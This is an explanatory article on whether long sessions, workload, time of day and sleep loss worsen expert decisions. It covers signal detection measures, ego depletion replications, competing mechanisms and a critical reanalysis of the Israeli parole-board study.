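# Fatigue, workload and time of day in expert decisions

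## How can one tell that a long session has made decisions worse?

Judges, doctors, nurses and other experts often make many similar decisions in a row, and researchers in psychology, medicine, law and economics have asked whether the later ones are worse. The best-known idea in the field is decision fatigue, the hypothesis that making many decisions pushes later ones towards the option that takes least effort. Often that is the status quo option, which leaves things as they are, such as refusing parole or ordering no test. The question matters wherever people make decisions for hours at a stretch, such as in courts, clinics and X-ray departments, and more recently among graders, who score, compare or label AI outputs for training or evaluation. The question is hard to answer from records of people at work, because much besides tiredness changes over a working day.

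### One working day

Take an invented radiologist, a doctor who interprets medical images. She slept five hours after a night on call and starts reading chest scans at 8 a.m. At 8.30 she has been reading for half an hour, at about ten scans an hour. By 5.30 p.m. the emergency department is busy and she is getting through twenty an hour. Her last break ended at three, and she has been awake for eleven hours. If she now misses a small tumour, any of four loads could have contributed:

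- Time on task is how long she has been deciding since her last break, in minutes or in cases. It has gone from half an hour to two and a half hours.
- Workload is how many cases she must handle at once or per hour, whatever the length of the session. It has doubled.
- Time of day is the hour on the clock, which affects alertness even in someone who has just started work.
- Lost sleep is the short night, and the long stretch awake since then adds to it.

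ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, makes similar distinctions for aircrew. Its definition of fatigue lists sleep loss or extended wakefulness, circadian phase (the state of the body clock) and workload as separate causes. "Workload" there covers any mental or physical activity, so it doesn't separate the pace of work from the length of the session.

Time on shift, time awake, time of day and workload usually change together. *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging*, a review, reports that radiologists' errors occurred on average 8.97 hours into the shift, with a peak between 10 and 12 hours. But someone ten hours into a shift has also been awake for longer, and it is later in the day. In *Workload as a predictor of radiographer preliminary image evaluation accuracy*, average workload rose by almost half from each shift of the day to the next, so comparing those shifts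 also means comparing workloads. Accuracy did not differ significantly between them. Sometimes workload is lower at night instead. Radiologists in *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* handled 20.22 reports an hour at night and 26.12 by day, and the correction rate at night was slightly lower, though not significantly so. Perhaps night work did no harm there, or perhaps the slower pace offset the harm.

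### Changed decisions and worse decisions

Many field studies count how often people choose an option. Suppose a doctor prescribes antibiotics to 40% of patients with a cough at nine in the morning and to 50% at four in the afternoon. If the patients are alike, the doctor's behaviour has changed, but the afternoon decisions are not necessarily worse, because some morning patients may have gone without drugs they needed. A steady rate would not show that the decisions stayed equally good either, since the doctor could prescribe to 40% at both times but choose the wrong patients in the afternoon. The study of Israeli parole boards that made the subject famous has the same limit, because it tracked how often judges granted parole and had no independent measure of who should have got it.

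Calling a decision wrong requires a reference standard, a right answer established independently of the decision. Cancer screening has a good one. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton (2019), in *Fatigue in radiology*, describe how the English breast screening programme exchanges data with the national cancer registry, so that researchers can learn years later who had cancer. Courts have a much poorer one. Shroff and Vamvourellis (2022), in *Pretrial release judgments and decision fatigue*, studied a large American court where judges deciding on bail may consider only whether the defendant will come back for the next hearing. Researchers can observe this only for defendants who were released, so they cannot tell whether a jailed defendant would have come back.

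Researchers often fall back on a second opinion, such as a senior radiologist's correction of a junior's report. The correction shows that the two disagree, but the senior may be wrong. Researchers can also give one person the same case twice. If a judge would release a defendant in the morning and set bail on the identical file in the evening, the two decisions cannot both be right, though the comparison does not show which is wrong. Such repeats can detect drift, a gradual change in how one person judges equivalent cases, even where no right answer exists.

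### Sensitivity and criterion

Where there is a reference standard, signal detection theory can divide a change in performance into two parts. Psychologists developed it for experiments on perception, but it fits any task of sorting cases into two kinds. Each scan gives the reader some impression of abnormality. Abnormal scans give a stronger impression on average, but the impressions from normal and abnormal scans overlap. The reader calls a scan abnormal when the impression passes a threshold. The hit rate is the share of abnormal scans that the reader calls abnormal, and the false-alarm rate is the share of normal scans that the reader calls abnormal.

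Sensitivity, written d', is how well a person tells the two kinds apart, whatever their leaning towards yes or no. (Medical papers often use "sensitivity" for the hit rate itself, which is a different quantity.) The criterion, written c, is how much evidence a person demands before saying yes. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

d' = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

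c = −[z(hits) + z(false alarms)] / 2

Here z(p) is the point on the standard normal curve, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that has a proportion p of the area to its left. So z(0.50) is 0, z(0.85) is about 1.04 and z(0.10) is about −1.28. A d' of 0 means that the person cannot tell the two kinds apart. A positive c means that the person leans towards no, and a negative c that they lean towards yes.

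An invented reader has, when fresh, 85% hits and 10% false alarms. Her d' is 1.04 + 1.28, about 2.32, and her c is −(1.04 − 1.28)/2, about 0.12. The table compares her fresh performance with two ways she might perform late in the day. In each case she reads 1,000 scans, of which 100 are abnormal.

| Reader | Hits | False alarms | d' | c | Scans flagged | Overall correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
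| Fresh | 85% | 10% | 2.32 | 0.12 | 175 | 89.5% |
| Only more cautious | 75% | 5% | 2.32 | 0.49 | 120 | 93.0% |
| Less able | 77% | 17% | 1.69 | 0.11 | 230 | 82.4% |

The hit rate falls by about the same amount in both late versions, so counting only missed abnormalities would not distinguish them. A study also needs to count false alarms, which rise when sensitivity falls and drop when the criterion gets stricter, as Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) explain in *Beyond detection rate*. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. The cautious reader misses ten more abnormal scans than the fresh one but still scores higher, because most scans are normal and she is right about more of those. Whether she has become worse depends on how one weighs a missed tumour against a needless follow-up. The less able reader misses more abnormal scans and raises more false alarms than the fresh one, which is worse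 however one weighs the two errors.

The distinction between a change in criterion and a loss of sensitivity also matters for choosing a remedy. Factory inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as the shift goes on, and Stanislaw and Todorov report that the usual cause is a change in criterion. They add that the remedies based on this finding would fail if the inspectors had lost sensitivity instead.

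The formulas separate sensitivity from criterion cleanly only if the impressions from both kinds of case follow normal curves with the same spread. Researchers cannot test that assumption with yes-or-no answers alone, so in careful studies readers also rate their confidence. A rate of exactly 0 or 1 gives an infinite z, and researchers then have to adjust the counts slightly. If a reader makes almost no false alarms at the start of the session, a stricter criterion can barely lower that rate further, and its effect becomes indistinguishable from a loss of sensitivity.

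A third possibility is that the person stopped looking for a while. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews 75 years of experiments in which people watch for rare signals, and describes a long dispute over whether time on task lowers sensitivity or only makes the criterion stricter. Klein and Feltmate point out that spells of inattention reduce both hits and false alarms, and so look like a mixture of lower sensitivity and a stricter criterion. If the invented reader says no to a random tenth of the scans without really looking, her hits fall to 76.5% and her false alarms to 9%. Her d' drops to about 2.06 and her c rises to about 0.31, although she judges the scans she does look at in the same way as before.

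### Three traps in field data

The kinds of case that arrive, known as the case mix, may change with the hour. Shroff and Vamvourellis analysed 96,318 arraignments, the first hearings at which a judge either releases a defendant or, usually, sets bail. Release rates fell by almost 20 percentage points between 9 and 11 a.m., but the share of felony charges and the type of defence lawyer also varied over the day. After adjusting for these, the defendant's record and other factors, they found a fall of about 6 points between 10 a.m. and 1 p.m.

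Researchers can adjust only for differences that were recorded, and an unrecorded difference can hide a real effect as easily as it can create a false one. The paper gives the example of rude defendants. If more of them appeared at 3 p.m. than at 5 p.m., and judges thought them less likely to return to court, release rates should rise between those hours. If the rates stayed flat instead, judges might have been growing harsher with fatigue.

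Selective dropout is a subtler distortion, which arises when one kind of case is less likely to appear late in a session. This can happen simply because people avoid starting a long case just before a break. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, simulated a judge who never tires or errs and who hears cases in random order. Favourable rulings took longer than unfavourable ones, and the judge postponed any case that would overrun the session. With five minutes left, only 12% of the favourable cases would still fit, compared with 46% of the unfavourable ones. Since 36% of all cases deserved a favourable ruling, about 13% of those still short enough to start would be favourable. The approval rate therefore falls with ordinal position (a case's place in the sequence since the last break), even though the judge's standards stay the same. The effect depends on someone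 being able to estimate, at least roughly, how long the next case will take, which is often possible from the thickness of its file.

Averages can also mislead because people differ so much. *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) studied nurses on a Swedish telephone advice line who rate how urgently each caller needs to be seen. A nurse at the lower quartile put 11.5% of calls in the top category, compared with 19.5% for a nurse at the upper quartile. The same few nurses worked most of the night shifts, so an hourly average could change just because different nurses were on duty. In the American court, the standard deviation between judges in release rates for identical cases was almost 10 percentage points, more than the adjusted change over the morning.

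Opposite changes can also cancel out. If tired nurses fall back on habit, and one nurse's habit is "wait" while another's is "immediately", the average rating may not change, so Andersson and colleagues also tested whether each nurse drifted towards her own most common rating for that type of complaint. Pooling can also make sensitivity appear to fall when it hasn't. Suppose two readers both keep a d' of 2.32 into the evening, but one becomes cautious (75% hits, 5% false alarms) and the other lenient (95% and 25%). Their averaged rates, 85% and 15%, give a d' of only 2.07.

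### What each study design can rule out

Ordinary records cover very large numbers of decisions with real stakes, but on their own they cannot rule out a change in the mix of cases. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton recall a British analysis that found higher death rates among patients admitted to hospital at weekends. The finding was used to argue for seven-day working, although an important part of the explanation was that weekend patients were sicker on arrival.

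Records are much more useful when they happen to contain a natural experiment. On the Swedish advice line, the morning and afternoon shifts overlapped between 1 and 5 p.m., and both took calls from the same queue. During the overlap, the morning nurses had been at work for 6.5 hours on average and the afternoon nurses for 0.6 hours. Comparing them therefore holds time of day and case mix steady while hours at work vary. The two groups differed by only 0.05 standard deviations in average urgency ratings, and the estimate was compatible with no difference. Without this comparison, one could easily have attributed to fatigue the rise over the whole day in the share of calls rated most urgent, from 14.8% at around 8 a.m. to 19.3% at around 6 p.m.

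This is strong evidence against a large effect of hours at work on those ratings. It is weaker evidence about accuracy, because the study had no reference standard for how ill the callers were. The morning nurses had presumably got up earlier too, so time awake and time at work are still correlated.

Decisions made just before and just after a break can also be compared. Shroff and Vamvourellis argue that chance largely decides whether a case comes up in the half hour before lunch or the half hour after, because the judges rarely know which case is next. The recorded characteristics of the cases were similar in both periods. Where people can see the queue and postpone long cases, fewer of those cases may be heard before the break, which would bias the comparison.

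Researchers who use records can also choose whether to measure tiredness by time of day, by a decision's place in the sequence or by hours worked, and they can interpret a change in almost any direction as fatigue. Andersson and colleagues therefore registered their hypotheses and their rules for excluding data before they had access to the calls.

Another approach is to have the same people read the same cases early and late, as several radiology experiments have done before and after a day's work. Neither case mix nor lasting differences between readers can then explain a change in performance. Because the researchers know the right answers, they can calculate both d' and c. However, this design does not separate the four loads, since the evening reading comes later in the day, after more work and after more hours awake. The test sets are also artificial, because abnormalities are rare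 in practice and experimenters add extra ones to get enough hits and misses to count. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton cite reasonable evidence that behaviour on such sets does not carry over to the clinic, and readers tend to detect a smaller share of abnormalities when these are rare.

Randomised trials are the best way to deal with differences that nobody recorded, such as how rude a defendant was. If chance decides which cases come late, or which readers get a break, the groups will be alike on average in everything else. A trial still needs a reference standard to measure error, and it needs enormous numbers of cases when the outcome is as rare as cancer. It also measures only the effect of what it randomised. The largest trial in this field, with data from over a million women, varied the order in which pairs of readers went through batches of about 35 mammograms, so it provides evidence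 about time on task within a batch but very little about the ninth hour of a shift.

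## Why would many judgements in a row change the next one?

Psychologists have proposed several explanations for why a long run of decisions might change the later ones, two of which don't require fatigue. If making decisions uses up some mental resource, forty short cases should tire a judge more than ten long ones that fill the same morning. If the effect depends on hours awake, the number of cases shouldn't matter and a short rest should do little to help. Some explanations predict that people will lean towards the easy option, while others predict more mistakes of every kind.

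### Self-control as a resource that runs down

The idea of decision fatigue grew out of ego depletion, a theory that the psychologist Roy Baumeister and colleagues introduced in 1998. They proposed that self-control, the ability to override a habit or impulse, is a limited resource, so using it on one task leaves less for the next, even if the tasks are otherwise unrelated. If weighing a case takes self-control, someone who has weighed many should increasingly choose the least demanding option. Choudhury and Saravanan (2026), in *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue*, give the example of German car buyers who became more likely to accept the default options after a run of complex choices.

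On this theory, a person's next decision is affected by how many decisions they have already made and how hard those were. Shroff and Vamvourellis infer from it that their bail judges would decide similar cases differently at different points in a session, and that a break would change the pattern again. Some versions identified the resource with blood sugar, which would make a meal matter more than a rest. This is one reason the Israeli parole boards' food breaks attracted so much attention. But Wiehler, Branzoli and colleagues (2022) point out in *A neuro-metabolic account* that the brain's total energy use hardly varies with what a person is thinking about. They add that a general shortage of fuel ought to impair vision as much as self-control.

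Defenders of ego depletion theory have since revised it. *The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, an essay by one of them, describes a self that starts conserving energy well before it runs out. It compares this to tired muscles, which can still produce full strength if the person is offered enough money, but are more tired afterwards. On the revised view, a depleted judge could still decide an important case carefully.

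### The replications

In the usual experiment, one group does a task that demands self-control while another does an easier version, and then both do a second task. Researchers report the result as Cohen's d, the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation (different from the d' of signal detection theory).

An early meta-analysis of published experiments gave a d of 0.62. With an effect that large, a randomly chosen person from the depleted group would do worse than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 67% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. But small studies are more likely to be published if their results are striking. Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016), in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications, and Sifting Signal from Noise*, report that another team corrected for this bias and got an estimate close to zero.

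*A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (2016) reports the same experiment run by 23 laboratories on a total of 2,141 people. The pooled effect was d = 0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15. Dang (2016), in a commentary with the same title, objected that the first task was too weak. In the original version, people got used to crossing out every letter "e" in a text and then had to resist that habit when the rules changed. The replication kept the complicated rules but left out the step in which people formed the habit.

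Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues restored it in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (2021). They asked specialists in ego depletion to propose tasks, and 36 laboratories tested 3,531 people. In 20 of the laboratories, participants crossed out every "e" on a page for seven minutes, then spent eight minutes on a second page, following either the same rule or a harder one. They then tried to trace figures, some of which were impossible to trace, for as long as they chose. In the other 16, participants wrote about a recent trip for five minutes, half of them without using the letters A or N, and then answered estimation questions such as how many seeds a watermelon contains.

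After planned exclusions, which removed 30% of the participants, d was 0.06 (−0.02 to 0.14). The data were about four times as likely under no effect as under an effect of around 0.30, the size the team had specified in advance. With everyone included, d was 0.08 and statistically significant. The clearest difference was in persistence. People given the harder crossing-out rule gave up on the figures 27 seconds sooner, out of nearly 17 minutes. *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2020), with 12 laboratories and 1,775 people, found a d of 0.10, or 0.16 without participants who might have been answering at random.

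Exerting self-control for a few minutes probably has a small effect on the next task, or none. This is hard to reconcile with the medium-sized effects reported in early studies. These laboratory experiments therefore give little support to claims of a large decline in a courtroom or clinic.

A more demanding first task does seem to make people less cautious in the next one. *Strong Effort Manipulations Reduce Response Caution* (Lin, Saunders and colleagues, 2020) reports four preregistered studies in which 686 people each did both a very demanding task and an easy one. After each they did a Stroop task, which involves naming the ink colour of a word that may spell a different colour. The researchers fitted a model in which a person gathers evidence until it reaches a boundary and then responds. Demanding work lowered the boundary, so people responded on less evidence, but they were no worse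 at suppressing the wrong response. Unlike a shift in criterion, a lower boundary makes hasty errors in both directions more likely. In an expert it could therefore look like a loss of sensitivity, although the expert could still do better by taking longer.

### From ten minutes to a working day

The replications are much weaker evidence about an eight-hour shift. In the experiment by Vohs and colleagues, the demanding part lasted eight minutes at most. Participants found it much harder than the easy version, but it did not make them very tired. Their average fatigue rating was 3.29 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2.89 in the other group. Comparing slightly tired people with slightly less tired ones cannot show what happens to exhausted people. The effect was larger among participants who reported more fatigue, but this finding was exploratory, and people who tire easily may differ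 in other ways too.

The experiments also test whether effort on one task affects a different one, whereas a radiologist does much the same task all day. Hours of repetition might produce an effect that ten minutes cannot, or they might make the work more routine, so that it needs less self-control. A null result after ten minutes is consistent with either possibility.

A few researchers have tried longer sessions. Ordali, Marcos-Prieto and colleagues (2024), in *Prolonged exertion of self-control causes increased sleep-like frontal brain activity*, extended the first task to about 45 minutes. Participants then played games for money, including one in which each player chose between a peaceful and an aggressive way of dividing a prize. In the first study, with 44 people, 86% of those who had done easy tasks chose peace, compared with 41% of those who had done demanding ones. The second study,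 with 403 people, also found less peaceful play after the demanding tasks. But most of the other games showed no difference, nor did a test of resisting automatic responses.

Mullette-Gillman, Leong and Kurnianingsih (2015) found in *Cognitive Fatigue Destabilizes Economic Decision Making Preferences and Strategies* that people's choices became less stable after 60 to 90 minutes of taxing work. An average over many people could easily hide this change.

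The experiments that come closest to a working day were run in Paris. Blain, Hollard and Pessiglione (2016) had found no fatigue effects in sessions of less than an hour, so for *Neural mechanisms underlying the impact of daylong cognitive work on economic decisions* they lengthened the work to about six hours, with two ten-minute breaks. One group did hard versions of memory and rule-switching tasks. The others did easy versions, or spent most of the day reading or playing video games. About once a minute during the tasks, participants chose between money now and a larger sum later. The hard-work group increasingly took the money now and the others did not, but the difference between them was only just significant on a one-sided test. Accuracy on the hard tasks began at about 95% and barely fell.

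Wiehler and colleagues repeated the design over 6.25 hours, with 24 people on hard tasks and 16 on easy ones. The hard-work group shifted towards options that paid less but needed less waiting, mental effort or physical effort. They did not become more reluctant to gamble, so they had not simply become more cautious. They also did not choose faster, as they probably would have if they had stopped thinking about the options. Both groups reported about the same increase in tiredness over the day.

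These samples are small, but they suggest that a day of hard mental work can change what people choose while they remain accurate at the work itself. Choosing less money now is a preference and has no right answer. If the result carries over to experts, it would probably appear in decisions where one option takes the expert extra effort, such as a test that somebody has to arrange and explain. The result gives little reason to expect experts to misread more scans.

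Comparing hard work with easy work also leaves out part of a shift's effect. Both groups had been awake and at their desks for the same hours, so any effect of those hours common to both groups cancels out. In the second Paris experiment, for example, accuracy fell slightly in both groups. The total effect of a working day could therefore be larger than the difference between the groups.

### Effort as a choice

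In *An opportunity cost model of subjective effort and task performance*, Kurzban, Duckworth and colleagues (2013) explain the same decline without assuming a resource that runs down. The mental processes that control attention can serve only a few tasks at once, so using them on one task means giving up the next-best use. In this model, the feeling of effort reflects the value of what is given up, and it prompts people to work less hard at the current task.

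Suppose reading a file carefully is worth 10 points to a judge and skimming it is worth 7. Skimming also frees her to think about something else, which is worth another 2 points in the morning. That brings skimming to 9, so she reads carefully. By late afternoon she has more on her mind, and that freedom is worth 4. Skimming now totals 11, so she skims. If a serious case raises the value of careful reading to 15, she reads carefully at any hour.

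*Feeling the force*, a study of simulated workdays, uses daydreaming as its example of an alternative that is always available and immediately pleasant. The model predicts that when the reward for a task is fixed, continuing gets steadily less attractive, so people withdraw effort. On this account, the number of decisions matters only if it makes the work duller. A change of task or a better reason to care should help, as should a break that satisfies the wish to do something else. Lin and colleagues' conclusion that people disengage after effort fits this account well.

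Raising the reward tends to improve performance even in exhausted people, which favours this view over the original resource theory. This finding does less to distinguish this view from the revised theory, in which people conserve energy. Under the revised theory, but not this view, a burst of well-rewarded effort should leave people worse off afterwards, because it would use up a real resource.

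Wiehler and colleagues raise two objections to a purely motivational account. The brain could switch to a better activity without producing a feeling of fatigue, and people with burnout or depression are too tired to enjoy even the alternatives. They propose that hard work really does make mental control harder to exert. After the day of hard tasks, they measured more glutamate, a chemical that nerve cells use to signal, in a part of the prefrontal cortex involved in control. They suggest that the brain limits further use of the region while it clears the excess. If so, breaks would have a physical function. *Interstitial Ion Regulation in Cognitive Fatigability and Delayed Recovery*, a review, reports that brain activity took several minutes to approach its earlier pattern after a memory task, and longer after a harder one. The glutamate finding is a correlation, though, so it does not establish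 that the chemical caused the change in choices.

### Watching for rare signals

Another line of research began with wartime radar operators, who missed signals during long watches. In *The breakdown of vigilance during prolonged visual search* (1948), Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps and report its occasional double steps. They missed more double steps as a two-hour watch went on, and most of the increase came in the first half hour. Alternating half-hours of watching and rest prevented this increase.

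The vigilance decline depends on time on task. People usually miss more signals the longer they watch, and this can happen when they have made hardly any positive decisions. Some researchers think that sustained watching is exhausting, and others that it is so monotonous that the mind wanders. People may also learn how rare the signals are and start to demand more evidence before reporting one. This would be a change in criterion without any fatigue, and it might be sensible.

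Reading screening mammograms resembles Mackworth's task, because nearly all of them are normal. A parole hearing resembles it much less, because somebody presents each case, the board has to respond, and neither granting nor denying parole is rare.

### The body clock and sleep pressure

The Swiss sleep researcher Alexander Borbély proposed in 1982 that two processes govern when people sleep. Sleep pressure builds up during waking hours and drains away during sleep. The body clock follows a cycle of about 24 hours regardless of how long someone has been awake. In a version that Borbély published with Serge Daan and Domien Beersma in 1984, sleep pressure lies between 0 and 1 and changes as follows, where S₀ is the starting level and t is in hours:

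Awake: S = 1 − (1 − S₀)e^(−t/18.2)

Asleep: S = S₀e^(−t/4.2)

In the model, someone who wakes with a sleep pressure of 0.20 reaches about 0.36 after four hours awake and 0.56 after eleven, however many decisions they make. Fifteen minutes with a cup of tea raises the pressure by the same amount as fifteen minutes of work, whereas an hour's nap removes about a fifth of it. The model therefore predicts little benefit from ordinary breaks, apart from any that rest provides through other mechanisms.

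The model predicts that a rested person can stay fairly alert into the evening, rather than declining steadily from nine to five, because the body clock increasingly promotes wakefulness during the day and offsets the growing sleep pressure. Late at night, the clock stops promoting wakefulness while sleep pressure is still high. The invented radiologist of the previous section, who slept five hours, starts her day with more sleep pressure than a rested colleague, so it takes less additional pressure to make her sleepy. The model doesn't predict which way a sleepy expert would lean, and lapses of attention should mainly produce errors rather than push her judgements in one direction.

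Sleep pressure may also build up locally, in the parts of the brain that have worked hardest. After their 45 minutes of demanding tasks, Ordali and colleagues' participants had more slow brain waves typical of deep sleep over frontal areas. Those with a larger increase were more likely to play aggressively. If this explanation is right, sleepiness depends partly on the kind of work, not only on the hours. However, the researchers say they have not shown that the waves caused the behaviour.

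### The previous case

A decision may also depend on the case just before it. Daniel Chen, Tobias Moskowitz and Kelly Shue (2016), in *Decision Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy*, studied American asylum judges, loan officers in India and baseball umpires. In all three groups, a decision in one direction made the same decision less likely in the next case, for reasons unrelated to that case's merits. The asylum judges were up to 3.3 percentage points more likely to refuse an applicant after granting the previous one. Chen and colleagues favour the gambler's fallacy as the explanation, the mistaken belief that a run of similar outcomes is due to end. After two strong applicants, a judge would expect a weak one and read the file accordingly. Another possible explanation is contrast, in which an ordinary case looks weak beside an excellent one. The effect was stronger after longer runs, and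 weaker among experienced people and when more time separated the cases.

This influence can produce errors all day without any trend. Suppose a judge grants 40% of the requests she hears first in a session, 37% of those that follow a grant and 42% of those that follow a refusal. Her approval rate for second cases is 0.40 × 37% + 0.60 × 42% = 40%, and it stays at 40% for every later position. A graph of approval rates over the session would be flat, although some applicants got a different answer because of the previous ruling. Glöckner notes that the Israeli parole rulings also correlated with the preceding ones. Adding a weak correlation of this kind to his simulation hardly changed the size of the artificial decline. To detect this influence, researchers have to look at pairs of neighbouring decisions. A break between two decisions should weaken the link between them.

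### Learning and warming up

People also get better with practice. A reader may need a few cases to warm up, and an examiner who does not yet know the standard of this year's candidates may hold back the highest marks at first. The examiner's later marks will differ from the early ones and will probably be more accurate. Learning depends on the number of cases, so a break should have little effect on it, though someone may need to warm up again afterwards.

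Learning can hide fatigue because it improves performance while fatigue worsens it. Ordali and colleagues gave participants no practice on their test of automatic responses, and they suggest that improvement and fatigue may have cancelled out. Blain and colleagues trained their participants the day before to reduce this problem. In the field, experienced staff should improve less through practice than newcomers, unless the cases or scoring rules are new to them too.

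### What each mechanism predicts

Several of these mechanisms can operate in the same person. *An Integrative Model of Effortful Control* argues for combining energy use, competing activities and the gradual weakening of overworked brain systems in one explanation. The table gives the prediction for each mechanism acting alone.

| Mechanism | What drives the change | Effect of a short break | Expected change |
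|---|---|---|---|
| Self-control as a resource | Number and difficulty of decisions | Restores it, at least partly | Towards the option that takes least effort |
| Effort allocation | Value of the task compared with other uses of attention | Helps if the task becomes more attractive; higher stakes help too | Less careful decisions, often the easy option |
| Vigilance decline | Time on task while watching for rare signals | Restores performance | More misses |
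| Body clock and sleep pressure | Time of day and hours awake | Little, unless the person naps | More lapses and errors, with no fixed leaning |
| Previous case | Content of the last few cases | Weakens the link across the break | Away from the last decision, with no necessary trend |
| Learning and warming up | Number of cases seen | Little, or a brief need to warm up again | More accurate and settled decisions |

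## Did Israeli judges refuse parole because a break was due?

The most famous evidence that a long session changes decisions comes from two Israeli parole boards. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), in *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, reported that judges approved about 65% of prisoners' requests at the start of a session and almost none at the end. After a break for food, approvals returned to about 65%. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had edited the article for its journal, and he described it that year in his bestseller *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. He thought that tiredness and hunger probably both played a part. Chatziathanasiou (2022), in *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, counted more than 1,400 citations by October 2021, many of them in arguments for giving judges automated help. Critics have since offered explanations that don't depend on judges being tired or hungry,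 and two of the original researchers have returned to the same setting to collect new data.

### What the judges did

The original data cover 1,112 rulings on 50 days over ten months. Eight judges, with an average of 22.5 years' experience, presided over the two boards, which handled about 40% of Israel's parole requests. A criminologist and a social worker advised the judge on each board. About 78% of the requests were for parole, and the rest were for changes such as removing a tracking device or moving to another prison. A judge heard about 23 cases a day and spent about six minutes on each.

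Two food breaks divided the day into three sessions. The late-morning snack lasted 38 minutes on average and lunch 57 minutes. Judges chose when to take the breaks, and the first two sessions ranged from 2 to 28 cases. Danziger and colleagues numbered cases from the start of each session, not by how many remained before the next break, so the eighth case could be the last in one session and in the middle of another.

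Approvals also fell among prisoners with similar records. For men with a rehabilitation plan and no earlier prison term, judges approved 52% to 63% of requests in the first three cases of a session, depending on how long the man had served. They approved 9% to 27% in the last three, although some of these groups contained fewer than 20 men.

The researchers then adjusted for the judge, the severity of the crime, the time served, earlier prison terms, any rehabilitation plan, and the prisoner's sex and ethnicity. They compared the first, second and third cases of each session with the later ones. In their basic model, six of these nine early positions had a statistically significant advantage. The first case after lunch had the largest advantage, with odds of approval (the chance of approval divided by the chance of refusal) about 18 times those of a fourth or later case in the same session.

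The study counted postponements as refusals, which made the fall in approvals look starker than it was for the prisoners. Postponements, usually for about a month, made up 48.4% of these refusals. Out of every 100 requests, judges approved about 36, finally rejected 33 and postponed 31. A postponement does preserve the status quo by keeping the prisoner in prison, but an approval rate near zero does not mean that judges turned everyone down for good. The well-known graph also left out the last 5% of the data from each session, because few sessions were long enough to include cases that late.

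Danziger and colleagues suggested that repeated decisions drained the judges' mental resources, as ego depletion theory predicts, and that tired judges fell back on the status quo. Approving a request did seem to take more effort. Approvals averaged 7.37 minutes and 90 words in the written ruling, compared with 5.21 minutes and 47 words for refusals. In a model that included both the minutes since the break and the number of cases, only the number of cases mattered, but the two rise together so closely that the comparison is weak evidence. The researchers did not measure tiredness or mood, and they could not separate the effects of food and rest because every break included a meal.

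Approvals went back up after each break, although the judges had by then been awake for longer, so hours awake cannot explain the rise. Something about the session itself could explain it, such as the judge's tiredness or the way cases were distributed within the session.

### How the cases came to be in that order

The curve is evidence about the judges only if early and late cases were alike. Danziger and colleagues argued that they were. They wrote that, with rare exceptions, cases were heard in the order in which the prisoners' lawyers arrived. Lawyers waited in a room from which they could not follow the hearings, and left by a different door. The judge learnt the details of a case only when the prisoner appeared. In surveys, lawyers and board members showed no awareness that position affected rulings, and the recorded characteristics of prisoners hardly varied with position in a session.

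In Scientific American's *Hungry Judges Dispense Rough Justice* (2011), Jeffrey Rachlinski, a law professor at Cornell who studies judges, called the finding too neat to be plausible. He suspected that judges had ordered their cases without the researchers realising. Jonathan Levav, one of the researchers, answered that the secretary of the proceedings had confirmed that the order was arbitrary.

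Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard soon published a more detailed objection in the journal that published the study. They reanalysed the original data, collected some of their own and interviewed court staff. The staff said that a board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and that prisoners without lawyers usually went last. In their data, prisoners without lawyers made up about a third of cases and succeeded 15% of the time, against 35% for those with lawyers. They also suspected that a lawyer with several clients would present the strongest case first.

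Those rates limit how much representation alone could explain. Even if every early prisoner had a lawyer and no late prisoner did, approvals would fall by 20 percentage points, from 35% to 15%, which is a third of the drop in the famous graph. Lawyers could have added to the drop by putting strong cases first, but nobody measured how often they did so.

The original researchers replied that the order of cases did not depend on the prison, and that too few lawyers had several clients for this to matter. They added legal representation to their models and reported that case order and the meal break still predicted rulings. Chatziathanasiou points out that the researchers knew which prison the prisoners came from on only five of the 50 days, and that they did not report whether the effect shrank once they adjusted for lawyers. If lawyers' arrival set the order, it is unclear when prisoners without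 lawyers would be heard. Hearing them after everyone else would be a natural solution, and the interviewees described this practice.

### Too large to be tiredness

Other critics objected to the size of the effect. Glöckner converted the fall in the approval rate, from 65% to 5%, into Cohen's d, the measure used in the experiments on ego depletion. The odds of approval fell from 1.86 (65/35) to 0.053 (5/95), a ratio of about 35. A standard conversion multiplies the natural logarithm of that ratio, 3.56, by √3/π, which gives a d of 1.96. The large replications of ego depletion found values of about 0.1 or less.

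The psychologist Daniel Lakens compared an effect of this size to the height difference between young Dutch men and women. He argued that if hunger impaired people's minds that much, society would fall into minor chaos every day shortly before lunch, and people would notice without a study. He therefore dismissed the finding outright.

That claim is too strong, because short laboratory tasks don't firmly limit how large the effect of a whole morning of hearings could be. The size of the effect makes it very unlikely that tiredness produced the whole curve, but tiredness could still account for a smaller part of it.

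### A judge who never tires

Glöckner's simulation of selective dropout shows how planning could produce part of the curve. The simulated judge has an hour for each session and postpones until after her break any case that would run over.

In the main version, approvals last 7.37 minutes on average and refusals 5.21, and both follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 2 minutes. If five minutes remain, only about 12% of approvals are short enough to fit, because they must be at least 2.37 minutes (1.19 standard deviations) shorter than average. For refusals the share is 46%, because they need to be only 0.21 minutes shorter than average.

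Of 100 waiting cases, 36 deserve approval and 64 deserve refusal. About 4.3 of the approvals (12% of 36) and 29.4 of the refusals (46% of 64) would fit. Approvals would therefore make up about 13% of the 33.7 cases that fit.

The other 66.3 cases would have to wait until after the break, and 31.7 of them, or 48%, are approvals. Approvals jump after a break in the simulation because a judge who puts off a long case starts her next session with it, and long cases are more often approvals.

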